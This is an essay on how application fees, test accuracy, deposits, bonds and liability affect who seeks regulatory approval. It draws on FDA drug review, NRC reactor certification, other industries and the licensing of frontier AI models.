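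## How a fee changes who applies for approval

A fee pays for reviewers, but it can also discourage some companies from applying. No test is perfect, so a company that knows its product is bad may submit it anyway and hope it passes. The more it costs to apply, the less attractive that gamble is. Economists call this screening, because companies with bad products drop out before the regulator has looked at them.

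### The break-even rule

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) analyzes approval as a game in which only the company knows whether its product is good. The regulator announces a test and commits to following the result. The company then decides whether to pay for a trial and earns a profit only if the product passes.

Let C be everything the company spends on applying, including trials and the fee. Let R be its profit after approval, before subtracting C, and let a be the chance that a bad product passes. A company with a bad product expects to earn a × R, so it will stay away if:

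a × R < C, or a < C ÷ R

If applying costs $10 million and approval is worth $1 billion, a company breaks even with a 1% chance of approval. If the test wrongly passes 5% of bad products, a company with a bad product can expect an average return of $50 million for its $10 million, so it applies. The regulator can deter it by making the test accurate enough that fewer than 1% of bad products pass, or by adding a fee of at least $40 million, which raises the total cost of applying to $50 million.

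*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) uses the same figures to show how much this matters. Suppose the test passes 80% of effective drugs, and companies have 20 ineffective candidates for every effective one. If all of them apply, the regulator approves 100 ineffective drugs for every 80 effective ones, so 56% of approved drugs don't work. If approval were worth only $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug would expect to lose $5 million by applying. With the same test, no such company would apply, and every approved drug would work.

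Tetenov argues that regulators should plan for an almost unlimited supply of bad proposals, since anybody can think of one. On that assumption, the best test is just strict enough to satisfy the break-even rule. A stricter test would refuse more good products without keeping out any more bad ones. A regulator who expects a reasonable share of good proposals should be somewhat more lenient, accepting a few slightly harmful products to approve more good ones. Regulators will find it hard to tell which situation they are in, because companies that were deterred never appear in their records.

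### Why trials deter more than fees do

Most of the money a drug company risks in seeking approval is the cost of the trials. In *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov (2017) compared an average Phase III cost of $119.2 million with an average profit of about $802 million, which means a company breaks even if its chance of approval is 14.9%. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times as much, so their break-even chance is only 2.7%.

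Bates and colleagues assume a cheaper set of trials, costing $50 million, because a company that was bluffing would choose small ones. They compare three simplified versions of the FDA's standards. Dividing the trial cost by the chance that an ineffective drug passes gives the profit above which bluffing pays:

| Evidence required | Chance that an ineffective drug passes | Bluffing pays if profit exceeds |
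|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| One trial with a stronger result | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | $1 billion |

The last standard is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. The FDA now requires a single trial by default. At the usual 2.5% error rate, that would make bluffing profitable when approval is worth more than $2 billion, though the supporting evidence the agency also wants should raise that threshold. An error rate of 25%, about what Isakov and colleagues calculated for pancreatic cancer drugs, would lower the threshold to $200 million. Bates and colleagues worry that such a lenient test would attract many unpromising drugs.

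The FDA's application fee of about $4.6 million adds little to this. If approval were worth $1 billion to a company with an ineffective drug, the fee alone would deter it from applying only if fewer than 0.46% of such drugs passed.

Companies also have reasons not to bluff that Bates and colleagues leave out of their calculation. Insurers may refuse to pay much for a drug with weak evidence, patients may sue, and a company's reputation with the FDA may suffer.

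### The same arithmetic for a frontier model

Suppose a developer knows that its model has a dangerous ability. It expects a profit of $5 billion from releasing the model, and applying for approval would cost $25 million, including tests, paperwork and the fee. The developer would break even with a 0.5% chance of approval, so it will apply unless the regulator's test catches at least 99.5% of such models.

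Tests of frontier models are unlikely to be that good. The agency in the earlier example, which tested 100 models, missed half of the dangerous ones when it used no safety margin. At that miss rate, the developer would need to have $2.5 billion at stake to be deterred. A 5-point margin reduced the misses to 15%, which lowers the necessary stake to $750 million, and a 10-point margin lowers it to $125 million. Better tests and larger stakes can therefore substitute for each other.

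The developer may have spent $1 billion training the model, but this doesn't deter it from applying, because it can't recover the money by not applying. Training costs can deter only a developer that hasn't trained its model yet. Even that developer risks only part of that cost, because it can still use a refused model internally or sell it in another country.

The developer could also change the model slightly and try again. If one fee covered three attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the model would have about a 14% chance of passing at least once, and the necessary stake would rise from $250 million to about $710 million. Tetenov notes that repeated attempts are harmless if the company pays the full cost each time, because a gamble that loses money on average still does so when repeated. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, reach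 a similar conclusion about studies that test several claims at once. The regulator needs a stricter test to the extent that the study's cost is fixed regardless of the number of claims, but needs no correction if the cost rises in proportion to that number.

The FDA's free resubmissions are fairly safe, because a company whose drug was refused usually has to pay for new evidence. A frontier developer might be able to retrain a model for a few days and resubmit it, so free resubmissions would be riskier for frontier AI.

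In theory, a fee could replace the test. If good products always earned more than bad ones, the regulator could set the fee above the profit from a bad product and below the profit from a good one, then approve everyone who paid. Tetenov derives this as an extreme case. It would be a bad way to license frontier models, because a dangerous model may be just as profitable as a safe one.

### Developers that are unsure

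The break-even rule assumes that the company knows its product is bad. Return to the drug worth $1 billion, and suppose the company thinks there is a 90% chance that it doesn't work. Its chance of passing is:

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%

The company expects to earn $125 million, so a $50 million stake won't deter it from applying. If many companies in this position applied, 36% of the drugs they got approved would be ineffective. That rate might be tolerable for drugs with mild side effects, but not for AI models that could cause a catastrophe.

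Tetenov found that the rule can still screen unsure applicants under certain conditions. The main one is that profit must not rise at an increasing rate as the product improves. Test results must also follow a suitable distribution, such as the normal distribution. Under these conditions, any company whose application would be expected to harm the public would also expect to lose money by applying.

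The result fails when the company stands to gain a lot from approval. In Tetenov's counterexample, a proposal has a 90% chance of harming the public by one unit and a 10% chance of benefiting it by one unit. The company earns 10 units if a beneficial proposal is approved and nothing if a harmful one is, and applying costs half a unit. Under the test set by the break-even rule, the company expects to gain about 0.34 units while the public expects to lose about 0.06. Frontier developers seem closer to this case, because a very good model could earn them enormous sums and they can't lose more than they own, however much harm a bad one does.

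Bates and colleagues show that their rule still keeps out bad products even if companies dislike risk, though some companies with good products may stay out too. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) therefore models the regulator's errors as depending on both risk preferences and private information. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) relaxes several of the original assumptions and has the regulator weigh wrongful approvals against wrongful refusals.

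### How a higher fee can lead to more wrongful approvals

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), by Carpenter and Ting, models a company that chooses when to apply for approval. Daniel Carpenter later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*. In the model, the company knows more than the regulator about how good its product is, but is still unsure. It can run up to two experiments, and the regulator also sees the results. At each stage the company can apply, withdraw or, if it hasn't yet run both experiments, run the next one. The regulator has a higher standard than the company.

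In this model, raising the cost of applying makes wrongful approvals more likely and wrongful refusals less likely. The regulator reasons that a company willing to pay more probably has a better product, so it approves more of the applications it receives. Companies with the worst products don't apply, but some whose products fall just short of the standard still do, and the regulator can't tell those products from ones just above it. The result does not apply if the cost is so high that the weaker type of company would stay out whatever the regulator did.

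Carpenter and Ting tested the theory on 1,071 drugs, partly by treating a drug's later withdrawal from a wealthy foreign market as a sign that the FDA had wrongly approved it. They assumed that the 1992 user fee law had made applying cheaper overall, because companies gained more from faster reviews than they paid in fees. The theory therefore predicted fewer wrongful approvals after 1992. Withdrawals fell clearly only among large companies' drugs with short development times. Many other things changed after 1992, so even that drop is weak evidence about fees.

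A fee that pays for faster review can attract good applicants while slightly discouraging bad ones. Around the time of the 1992 law on drug review fees, the FDA estimated that an extra month on the market was worth about $10 million to a company. If a $4.6 million fee paid for enough staff to finish a review six months sooner, the time saved would be worth $60 million to a company whose drug was approved. A company with an effective drug and an 80% chance of approval would gain $48 million on average, or $43.4 million after the fee. A company with an ineffective drug and a 5% chance would gain $3 million on average, which is $1.6 million less than the fee.

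### Who pays for the research, and when it stops

In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) assume that the company and the regulator begin with the same belief about the product, rather than that the company knows more. Both see the test results as they arrive. The company pays for testing as long as it continues, and stops when the results are good enough to win approval or so poor that further testing isn't worth the cost.

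The company gives up on testing too early for society's good, because it pays for all the research but ignores what patients would gain from an effective drug. A stricter standard makes it give up even sooner. A regulator that cares only about patients should therefore promise in advance to accept somewhat weaker evidence than it would demand once testing was under way. If research is expensive enough and the regulator ignores the company's profits and research costs, society may do better still by letting the company decide when to stop testing and ask for a single yes-or-no decision.

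The advice can reverse if the regulator counts everyone's costs and benefits. When the price of an approved drug is high, companies run too many trials of unpromising drugs, so the regulator should commit to a stricter standard to discourage those trials.

Henry and Ottaviani don't analyze user fees, but their model suggests that a fee's effect depends on when it is due. A fee due before testing starts affects only the decision to begin, because the developer can't get it back by stopping. Hourly charges during testing make each further test more expensive, so a developer may abandon a good AI model after a few discouraging results. A fee due on approval has a similar effect, since it reduces the reward for continuing. A regulator that wants to screen applicants without discouraging research should therefore charge most of the fee at the start.

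This model fits frontier AI better than Tetenov's in one respect, because developers are often surprised by what their own models can do. They still know more than the regulator about their training data and problems they have seen in internal use. Screening should therefore work best against dangers the developer has found and hardly at all against those nobody has noticed.

### Small good applicants and large bad ones

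A flat fee can deter companies with good products while companies with bad ones still apply. Suppose applying costs $45 million in total, and an effective drug has an 80% chance of approval while an ineffective one has a 5% chance. A company with an effective drug worth $50 million if approved expects to earn $40 million, so it doesn't apply. A company with an ineffective drug worth $1 billion if approved expects to earn $50 million, so it does. At these pass rates, a rising flat fee deters the company with the effective drug first whenever that drug is worth less than a sixteenth as much as the ineffective one.

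Discounts for small companies can help. If an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of approval and would be worth $50 million if approved, it would bring in only $2.5 million on average, so a $10 million trial deters its maker even without a fee. But this reasoning depends on the possible profit, not on the company's current size. A small AI developer might expect billions from its first model, and a discount would then make the fee a weaker screen where it was needed.

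Bates and colleagues suggest instead that the regulator limit how much an approved product may earn. If 5% of bad products pass the test, a company could earn up to 20 times what it risked. A company expecting to earn $1 billion would need to risk $50 million, while one expecting $50 million would need to risk $2.5 million. The regulator wouldn't have to estimate either market, because a company that risked too little would be limiting its own profit. Companies could also earn a higher limit with stronger evidence. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends this framework to experiments that change as results come in.

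The limit would be hard to enforce in practice. The FDA does not cap drug companies' profits, and a frontier model's profits would be harder to measure than a drug's, since much of the model's value may come from use inside the company. A fee based on a product's expected sales would be a rougher version of the same idea.

### Deposits and bonds

Every applicant pays the same fee, including those with good products. If the regulator instead takes a deposit and returns it on approval, the cost falls mostly on applicants that fail. A bond remains at stake after approval, and the company loses it if the product causes serious harm.

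The table compares these methods for the developer with $5 billion to gain and $25 million in other application costs. As in the earlier cost-benefit example, a dangerous model has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year and a safe one has a 1% chance. A safe model has a 90% chance of passing the test. For each method, the table shows how much money must be at stake to deter a developer that knows its model is dangerous, and the average cost to a developer with a safe model. The figures exclude the cost of borrowing that money and assume the developer earns its $5 billion even if a catastrophe follows.

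| Method | Stake if 5% of dangerous models pass | Average cost to a safe applicant | Stake if 50% pass | Average cost to a safe applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | $225 million | $225 million | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Deposit, lost if refused | $237 million | $24 million | $5.0 billion | $495 million |
| Bond, lost after a catastrophe | $15 billion | $135 million | $16.5 billion | $149 million |

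When the test is accurate, a deposit deters dangerous applicants as well as a fee does and costs safe applicants almost ten times less. A deposit is much less attractive when the test is poor, because a larger number of dangerous models pass and their developers get the deposits back. Test accuracy barely affects how attractive a bond is, because the developer loses the bond over what the model does rather than how it scored. Bonds therefore suit frontier AI better in principle, since its tests are unreliable.

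A regulator that kept forfeited deposits would profit from refusing applications, so the money should go to the Treasury. A developer with a large deposit at risk would also have a strong reason to hide bad news during the review, unless it could get part of the deposit back by withdrawing its application.

Few developers could set aside $15 billion for the bond. If doing so cost 3% a year, a safe applicant would pay $450 million a year. Even that bond would cover only 1.5% of the damage from a $1 trillion catastrophe. The regulator would also have to decide how long to hold the money, and would have to prove that the model had caused the harm.

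### Liability and insurance

Liability works like a bond equal to everything the company owns, except that the company doesn't have to set the money aside. In the same example, with 5% of dangerous models passing, liability would deter a developer with more than $15 billion in assets from submitting the dangerous model, but not one with $10 billion. Liability is therefore weakest against companies with few assets, which are the ones a flat fee burdens most. A large company could also reduce its risk by releasing the model through a subsidiary with few assets.

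Liability is less effective at deterring applications for moderately dangerous models. If the chance of a catastrophe were 3%, it would deter only developers with at least $150 billion in assets, so the company with $100 billion in the earlier cost-benefit example would still apply. A company cannot lose more than it has, a limit economists call the judgment-proof problem.

Compulsory insurance addresses part of this by making the developer pay for the risk in advance. Suppose the law required $50 billion of cover, and an insurer expected to pay out $15 billion on the dangerous model and $500 million on the safe one. If the insurer could tell them apart, the premium for the dangerous model would exceed the developer's whole profit. If it couldn't, and thought that a tenth of applicants were dangerous, it would charge everyone about $2 billion, which the developer of the dangerous model would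 be willing to pay. Insurance can therefore screen applicants only if insurers can judge risk well, and they have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on.

Full cover for a $1 trillion loss would cause the opposite problem. The fair premium for the safe model would be $10 billion, twice the developer's profit, even though the model would bring society $20 billion in benefits. The developer would not release it, because most of those benefits would go to other people.

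Insurers could not pay for such a loss anyway. American reactor owners must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site and share the cost of larger accidents among themselves, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. The Japanese government estimates that the Fukushima accident has cost well over $100 billion.

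## What happens when fees are too high

A fee that keeps out bad applications can also keep out good ones, especially from applicants with little money. But companies that complain about the price of approval often combine the fee with the costs of producing evidence and waiting for a decision. Cutting the fee does little for a company whose main expense is trials or delay.

### Fee, evidence and delay

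The table compares a typical new drug with the first small reactor the NRC certified, designed by the American company NuScale. A design certification approves a standard reactor design that companies can later apply to build at particular sites.

| Burden | A new drug | NuScale's reactor design |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $4.6 million | About $70 million |
| Evidence | $119 million | About $430 million or more |
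| Waiting | $120 million | About $190 million |

The fee is about 2% of the total cost for the drug and 10% for the reactor. The drug figures use Tetenov's average cost for Phase III trials and assume a 12-month wait at $10 million a month, the FDA's estimate from around 1992. With inflation, the wait would cost more today.

The reactor's waiting cost is the roughest estimate. It assumes that NuScale had already spent $500 million when its 41-month review began and could have earned 10% a year on that money elsewhere. NuScale was still finishing parts of its design during the review, so a faster decision would have saved it less than the estimate.

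### What NuScale paid

NuScale spent more than half a billion dollars developing its design certification application and getting it through review, according to *Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review* (Bergman, 2021), a letter from the company to the NRC. A company press release on Business Wire gave a similar figure, and 2 million hours of labor, for preparing the application alone, so the full cost may have been higher.

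The NRC's fees were a small part of this. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, reported in *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018) that NuScale paid $12 million during eight years of discussions before it applied and another $28 million in the first 14 months of the review. NuScale expected to pay $67 million to $77 million in all, compared with the NRC's original forecast of $40 million.

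Gilbert, Greenwald and Ibarra (2021), in *Unlocking Advanced Nuclear Innovation*, a study for a group that promotes advanced reactors, estimated the total at $70 million. That fits the workload. Bergman counted over 250,000 hours of review, and the NRC's rate averaged about $280 an hour in those years:

250,000 × $280 = $70 million

A fee that a company pays long before it sells anything costs more than its face value. If NuScale had to wait ten years for its first revenue and its investors wanted a 10% annual return, it would need to earn about $180 million to cover its $70 million in fees.

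Taxpayers bore much of the expense. The Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* (2020) reports more than $400 million in federal funding since 2014. Gilbert and colleagues report that a significant part of this support went to fees and the engineering work needed to answer reviewers' questions. A competitor without this support would have had to raise that money from investors.

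People sometimes attribute all of a developer's costs to the regulator. The NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) responded to claims that licensing or certifying another advanced design cost $800 million. The agency explained that most of that sum was the designer's own spending on development and testing. A responsible company would do much of this work without a regulator, although reviewers can add to it by asking for more.

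### Who caused the extra hours

The main complaint about hourly billing is that applicants pay for the regulator's slowness. The NRC sometimes gives an estimate, but until it introduced caps in October 2026, applicants owed the full cost even if it far exceeded the estimate. Gilbert and colleagues add that the first company with a new technology pays for the NRC to learn about it. If the first review takes 250,000 hours and what the NRC learns cuts the next one to 150,000, the first applicant has in effect paid for 100,000 hours of training that helps its competitors.

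The price of reviewing a nuclear reactor design has risen sharply. The Nuclear Energy Institute lists review costs of $24 million and $32 million, in 2017 dollars, for two designs certified in 1997. Reviews of two designs submitted in 2007 had cost $91 million and $95 million by 2015, and neither design had been certified. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hourly rate rose by about 40% after inflation between the two periods, so most of the increase came from more hours of review. Some designs need more scrutiny than others, but the institute argues that newer designs are safer and should need less.

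Bergman complained that NuScale often gave in on points its engineers considered irrelevant to safety, because arguing would take time and add to the bill. In one dispute, NRC staff wanted details of the shielding around pipes that pass through a wall of the reactor building. Earlier applicants could leave those details until the final design. NuScale wanted a neutral official to settle such disagreements.

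The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022) blamed much of the extra work on NuScale. The company applied before it had finished the required piping design or tested an important new valve in the emergency cooling system. The later tests led to many design changes, which the staff then had to review. NuScale also asked for 60 days to answer each question instead of the 30 the NRC had proposed, and met the longer deadline only about 70% of the time.

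The NRC's staff rejected a new appeal process because applicants could already take disputes to senior managers. But they admitted that the agency had begun the review without giving NuScale an estimate of the resources it would take, had exceeded its internal estimates, and could not clearly show that it had spent the most hours on the most important risks.

Some of the extra work concerned serious hazards. For example, reviewers had to consider whether boron, which reactors use to slow the nuclear reaction, could move around during an accident and let the reaction restart. NuScale changed its design in response to this and other problems. IEER (2023), a research institute critical of nuclear power, argued that serious safety concerns remained as the company moved on to a later version.

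I think NuScale should have paid for the hours its redesigns required, but there is little reason to charge one company for training the regulator's staff. The fees also did not determine whether the reactor was built. NuScale and a group of western utilities canceled the company's first planned plant in November 2023, after its estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion. The NRC's fees were less than 1% of the later estimate.

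### Lower rates, caps and deadlines

Fees for a review like NuScale's would now be much lower. The 250,000 hours would cost about $84 million at the current standard rate, but $38.5 million at the reduced rate that Congress created in the 2024 ADVANCE Act. New caps lower this further, so the NRC now charges at most $33.6 million for a new design certification at the standard rate and $17.0 million for an advanced reactor.

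The two caps cover the same work at different hourly rates, so they reveal how many hours the NRC expects to need:

($33.57 million − $16.97 million) ÷ ($337 − $154) ≈ 91,000 hours

The remaining $3 million is for contractors. According to an NRC table, six past certifications took an average of 179,395 staff hours and a minimum of 108,000. The NRC therefore expects to review a new design in fewer hours than it needed for any of those six. It says it based the caps on past reviews, excluding outliers, and on efficiencies it has achieved or expects. If an advanced reactor's review took the average number of hours, the bill would be about $30.6 million, and taxpayers would apparently pay $13.7 million of it.

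Waiving the review fees would have cut NuScale's half-billion-dollar total cost by only about a seventh. President Trump's May 2025 order therefore also addressed delay. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes an 18-month deadline for decisions on building and operating reactors. Separately, the order gave the NRC 18 months, until late November 2026, to revise its regulations.

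Around May 2026, POWER Magazine counted 27 planned rules, of which the NRC had finished five and proposed seven. The agency introduced the fee caps before the fixed deadlines that the caps were meant to enforce. In October it finished the rule on reusing government test data, which Newsroom America called the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations under the order.

In November the NRC narrowed the work of its outside safety committee, which had held about 40 meetings on NuScale's design. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will focus on new technologies and the issues most important to safety. Bergman had asked for a similar change in 2021. The narrower role should save time, but the committee will be less likely to catch a mistake in a part of the design that staff consider routine.

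Reviews were already getting faster before these changes. In May 2025, the NRC approved NuScale's second, more powerful design 22 months after accepting the application. The order had been issued only six days earlier, and the reduced rate did not begin until October. The reviewers also knew the technology from the first design.

The NRC's 2026 budget increased partly because the agency expected more work on advanced reactors. Data centers' demand for electricity and federal support for nuclear power were growing at the same time, so the increase does not show that lower fees attracted applicants.

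### What fees did in other industries

Fixed charges are hardest on small companies because they have fewer sales to spread the charges over. Congress created generic drug fees in 2012, including an annual charge for each factory that makes finished drugs. In its fee notices, the FDA counted 758 of these factories in fiscal 2013 and 675 in fiscal 2017. The number in the United States fell by 22%, from 325 to 255, while the number abroad fell by 3%.

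Over the same period, the annual fee for an American factory rose from $175,389 to $258,646. This comparison has no control group, and foreign competition may explain many of the closures. Still, a shared revenue target can make the problem worse, because when a factory closes, the remaining ones have to cover its share. The drop in the number of factories would by itself have raised the average fee by about 12%.

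The economists Berndt, Conti and Murphy argued in 2017 that the structure of the FDA's generic drug fees favored large manufacturers. Congress changed that structure the same year. The FDA stopped charging factories that did not yet make an approved generic and began charging companies an annual fee based on how many approvals they held.

For medical devices, the clearest evidence concerns delay. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared the first high-risk device of each type with those that followed. The first spent about 7 months (34%) longer in review, which Stern estimated would add at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market. Small companies were less likely to be first. Novel technology explained little of the delay, but approval times fell after the FDA published clear guidelines. This supports the complaint by Gilbert and colleagues that the first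 companies pay for the regulator's learning, and suggests that clear standards can help them more than a fee discount.

Companies can also launch their products elsewhere. Makower, Meer and Denend surveyed more than 200 device companies in 2010. For devices of low or moderate risk, companies reported an average of 31 months from first contacting the FDA to clearance, compared with 7 months for the European process. They reported spending an average of about $24 million on work related to FDA requirements, while the standard application fee was about $4,000. The industry supported the survey and companies chose whether to answer, so these averages may overstate the time and cost of FDA clearance. Even a tenth of that spending would be hundreds of times the fee.

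Chemical companies can sometimes respond to a higher fee by changing what they apply for. In 2018 the EPA raised its fee for reviewing a new chemical from $2,500 to $16,000. It planned for about 460 full notices a year but has since received far fewer. The stricter review standard from 2016 could explain much of the decline, so it is unclear how much the fee contributed.

The rules gave companies ways to pay less. An exemption for chemicals made in small quantities cost $4,700, and a company could often put up to six closely related chemicals in one notice for a single fee. Bundling can save reviewers work when the chemicals are similar, but it can also lead a company to delay the first chemical until the others are ready.

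Pesticide makers dropped products for minor crops because of the cost of producing the evidence regulators required. In a 1995 study of the industry from the 1970s to about 1990, US Department of Agriculture economists Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo found that regulation encouraged companies to abandon registrations for these crops and favored large firms over small ones. If a company spends $500,000 to test residues on a crop that brings in $40,000 of profit a year, it needs more than 12 years to recover the money, even without interest, while it might recover the cost of the same test on corn in weeks.

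A US government program called IR-4 addresses this by producing the missing data for small crops at public expense, and EPA exempts its applications from fees. The program helps more than a fee waiver alone would, because the data usually cost more than the review.

Higher costs also kept out some products that society might not want. In a 1998 study, Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo estimated that a 10% increase in regulatory costs, about $1.5 million per pesticide, reduced the number of new pesticides with higher toxicity by 5%.

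Patent offices provide better evidence about the effect of fees alone, because they have changed their fees many times. De Rassenfosse and van Pottelsberghe (2012) used about 30 years of data from the American, European and Japanese offices and found that a 10% higher fee reduced applications by about 3%. The same percentage increase should have a smaller effect on applications for drugs or reactors, because patent applicants don't need to run safety trials and the fee is therefore a larger part of their costs.

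### Which AI developers a fee would hurt

For a leading AI company, the largest cost of approval would probably be delay. In the earlier example, a developer expected to earn $5 billion from a model and to spend $25 million on applying. Suppose $5 million of that is the fee and the rest pays for tests and paperwork. If the model earns its profit evenly over a year before a better one replaces it, each month of delay costs about $417 million. A three-month review would cost up to $1.25 billion, or 250 times the fee.

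The fee would matter much more to developers with small budgets:

| Budget | $5 million fee | Fee plus $20 million of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run, $1 billion | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Start-up's total funding, $20 million | 25% | 125% |
| Final training run of DeepSeek-V3, $5.6 million | 89% | 446% |
| Training run of Evo 2, about $2.8 million | 180% | 890% |
| University project, $500,000 | 1,000% | 5,000% |

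DeepSeek's self-reported figure of $5.6 million excludes earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases. The Evo 2 estimate assumes its developers paid $2 an hour for H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed.

Neither of these models used enough computing power to cross the European or American thresholds. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million in chip time alone, so a $5 million fee would add less than 4% and is unlikely to stop anyone who can afford the run. A run at the 2024 model bill's line of 10^24 FLOP costs only about $1.4 million, so the same fee would stop many projects. A fee triggered by a capability threshold could have the same effect if a model that was cheap to train crossed it.

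High fees would harm university laboratories, nonprofits and small start-ups if the rules covered their models. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may also never earn back the fee on a useful model, because much of the benefit goes to people who pay them nothing. The same can happen with a pesticide for a small crop. A large company such as Meta could pay anyway, but a small developer might stop publishing its weights. American users could still download foreign models whose developers had paid no fee, unless the law restricted those too.

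Larger developers might respond by changing what they release. If only public release required a fee, a company could keep a specialized model for internal use. If every new version required a fee, it could combine many small changes into one large release. That release would be harder to test, and waiting for it could delay safety fixes.

In a 1990 Nuclear Regulatory Commission survey cited by Gilbert and colleagues, one respondent said that review fees discouraged companies from submitting technical reports that could have improved safety. An AI regulator could avoid discouraging safety fixes by reviewing them for free, as long as it checked that they did not also make the model more capable in dangerous areas.

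## What happens when fees are too low

An agency with too little money can make applicants wait, or it can spend less time on each application. The FDA made companies wait for drug reviews until Congress let it charge them fees in 1992. Critics say the deadlines that came with the fees then pushed reviewers to rush.

### Drug review before 1992

By law, the FDA had 180 days to review most drug applications. By 1992 it was taking more than three times as long on average, according to the biotechnology industry's trade association (BIO, 2026), and many drugs reached patients abroad first. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* reports that the agency blamed a shortage of reviewers. An earlier report from the service, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992*, adds that the science had become more demanding while the agency's resources shrank.

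A small shortage of staff can produce a long queue. If an agency receives 100 applications a year and can finish 90, then after five years 50 applications are waiting, and a new applicant waits almost seven months before review begins. The FDA told Congress in its fiscal 1995 report that its overdue applications equaled half a year of submissions when the fee program began.

Federal officials had considered charging drug companies fees since the 1950s, according to *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, a history by FDA officials Woodcock and Junod. The companies had resisted, partly because the Treasury might have kept the money. The 1992 law reserved the fees for drug review. It also let the FDA collect them only if Congress kept up its own funding, so that legislators couldn't use the fees to replace tax money.

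In return, the FDA promised to clear the backlog and work towards deadlines. The targets were the same as today's, except that the FDA had 12 months to review a standard application, which the 1997 renewal began to shorten to 10. The first application fee was $100,000. The FDA estimated that an extra month on the market was worth $10 million, so a company recovered the fee if its drug went on sale about seven hours sooner.

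The money paid mostly for staff. The number of staff reviewing new drugs rose from 1,277 in 1992 to 2,503 in 2004, according to the FDA white paper *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*.

### How much faster reviews became

Approval times fell sharply after the law passed. These figures cover the time from a company's application to final approval, including any time the company spent fixing problems:

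| Period | Average, in months | Median, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1986 | 33.6 | 27.1 |
| 1987–1992 | 28.2 | 23.8 |
| First fee program, from 1992 | 18.6 | 16.2 |
| Second fee program, from 1997 | 16.1 | 12.3 |

Reviews were already getting faster before 1992, so the fees don't account for the whole drop in approval times. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005), in *Industry funding of the FDA*, tried to estimate the fees' share using data on 662 new drugs, adjusting for the type of disease, priority status and several other differences. Approval times were falling by about 1.7% a year before the fees, by 9% or 10% a year under the first fee program, and by about 5% a year under the second. The researchers attributed roughly two-thirds of the ten-month drop between 1992 and 2002 to the fee law.

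That estimate assumes the old trend would otherwise have continued. It might not have, because AIDS activists were also pressuring the FDA, and the agency had started new programs to speed up drugs for life-threatening diseases. There was no comparable group of drugs outside the fee program to check the estimate against.

Staffing data provide more direct evidence. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 staff the FDA added. The amount of funding seemed to matter much more than its source, so tax funding could probably have sped up reviews just as much. This rate can't hold indefinitely, because the 1,226 reviewers added by 2004 would then have shortened reviews by 40 months, which is longer than the average review took before the law.

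### Comparing the gains with the possible harm

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated the value of this speed. For 284 drugs, they used the earlier results to predict how much later each would have reached the market without the law. They then used each drug's sales to calculate the value that would have been lost to the delay. Companies gained about $11 billion after paying the fees, and patients gained between $7 billion and $19 billion, depending on how much of a drug's value its maker could capture through the price. The total was $18 billion to $31 billion.

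To compare the gains with harm to patients, they converted dollars into years of life. The gains were equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 years of life at $100,000 per year, or 60,000 to 103,000 at $300,000 per year.

To estimate the harm, the researchers used nine drugs that companies had submitted under the fee program and later withdrew for safety reasons. They assumed that the FDA would never have approved these drugs without the law, and that the drugs had helped nobody. The FDA's database linked the drugs to 3,252 deaths, or about 55,600 lost years of life. Even the researchers' lowest estimate of the gains was slightly larger.

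The comparison is less favorable if only benefits to patients count. In the low case, $11 billion of the $18 billion is company profit. The remaining $7 billion, which goes to patients, is worth 70,000 years of life at the lower price per year but about 23,000 at the higher one, which is well below the estimated harm.

The true harm may exceed the figure that Philipson and colleagues call an extreme upper bound. Doctors report side effects voluntarily and miss many of them, particularly when a drug causes a common illness. The database linked 1,349 deaths to the painkiller Vioxx, but the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Philipson and colleagues also leave out about 16,000 hospital stays that did not end in death, and any harm from drugs that stayed on the market.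 On the other hand, they blame the fee law for every withdrawal, which surely overstates its role, since even long before 1992 the FDA approved drugs that it later regretted approving.

### Whether faster reviews made drugs less safe

Companies withdrew about 2% to 3% of new drugs for safety reasons both before and after the law. Berndt and colleagues found no significant difference in the number or timing of withdrawals. But withdrawals are so rare that this comparison could miss a large increase. If the FDA had approved 330 drugs before the law and 330 after it, and the withdrawal rate had doubled from 2.5% to 5%, an ordinary statistical test would have detected the difference only about 40% of the time.

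The results look worse when black-box warnings, the FDA's most serious label warnings, are counted along with withdrawals. Frank and colleagues found in 2014 that 26.7% of drugs approved after the law had received a black-box warning or been withdrawn within 16 years, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it. Better monitoring could explain some of this increase, since an agency that looks harder for problems will issue more warnings.

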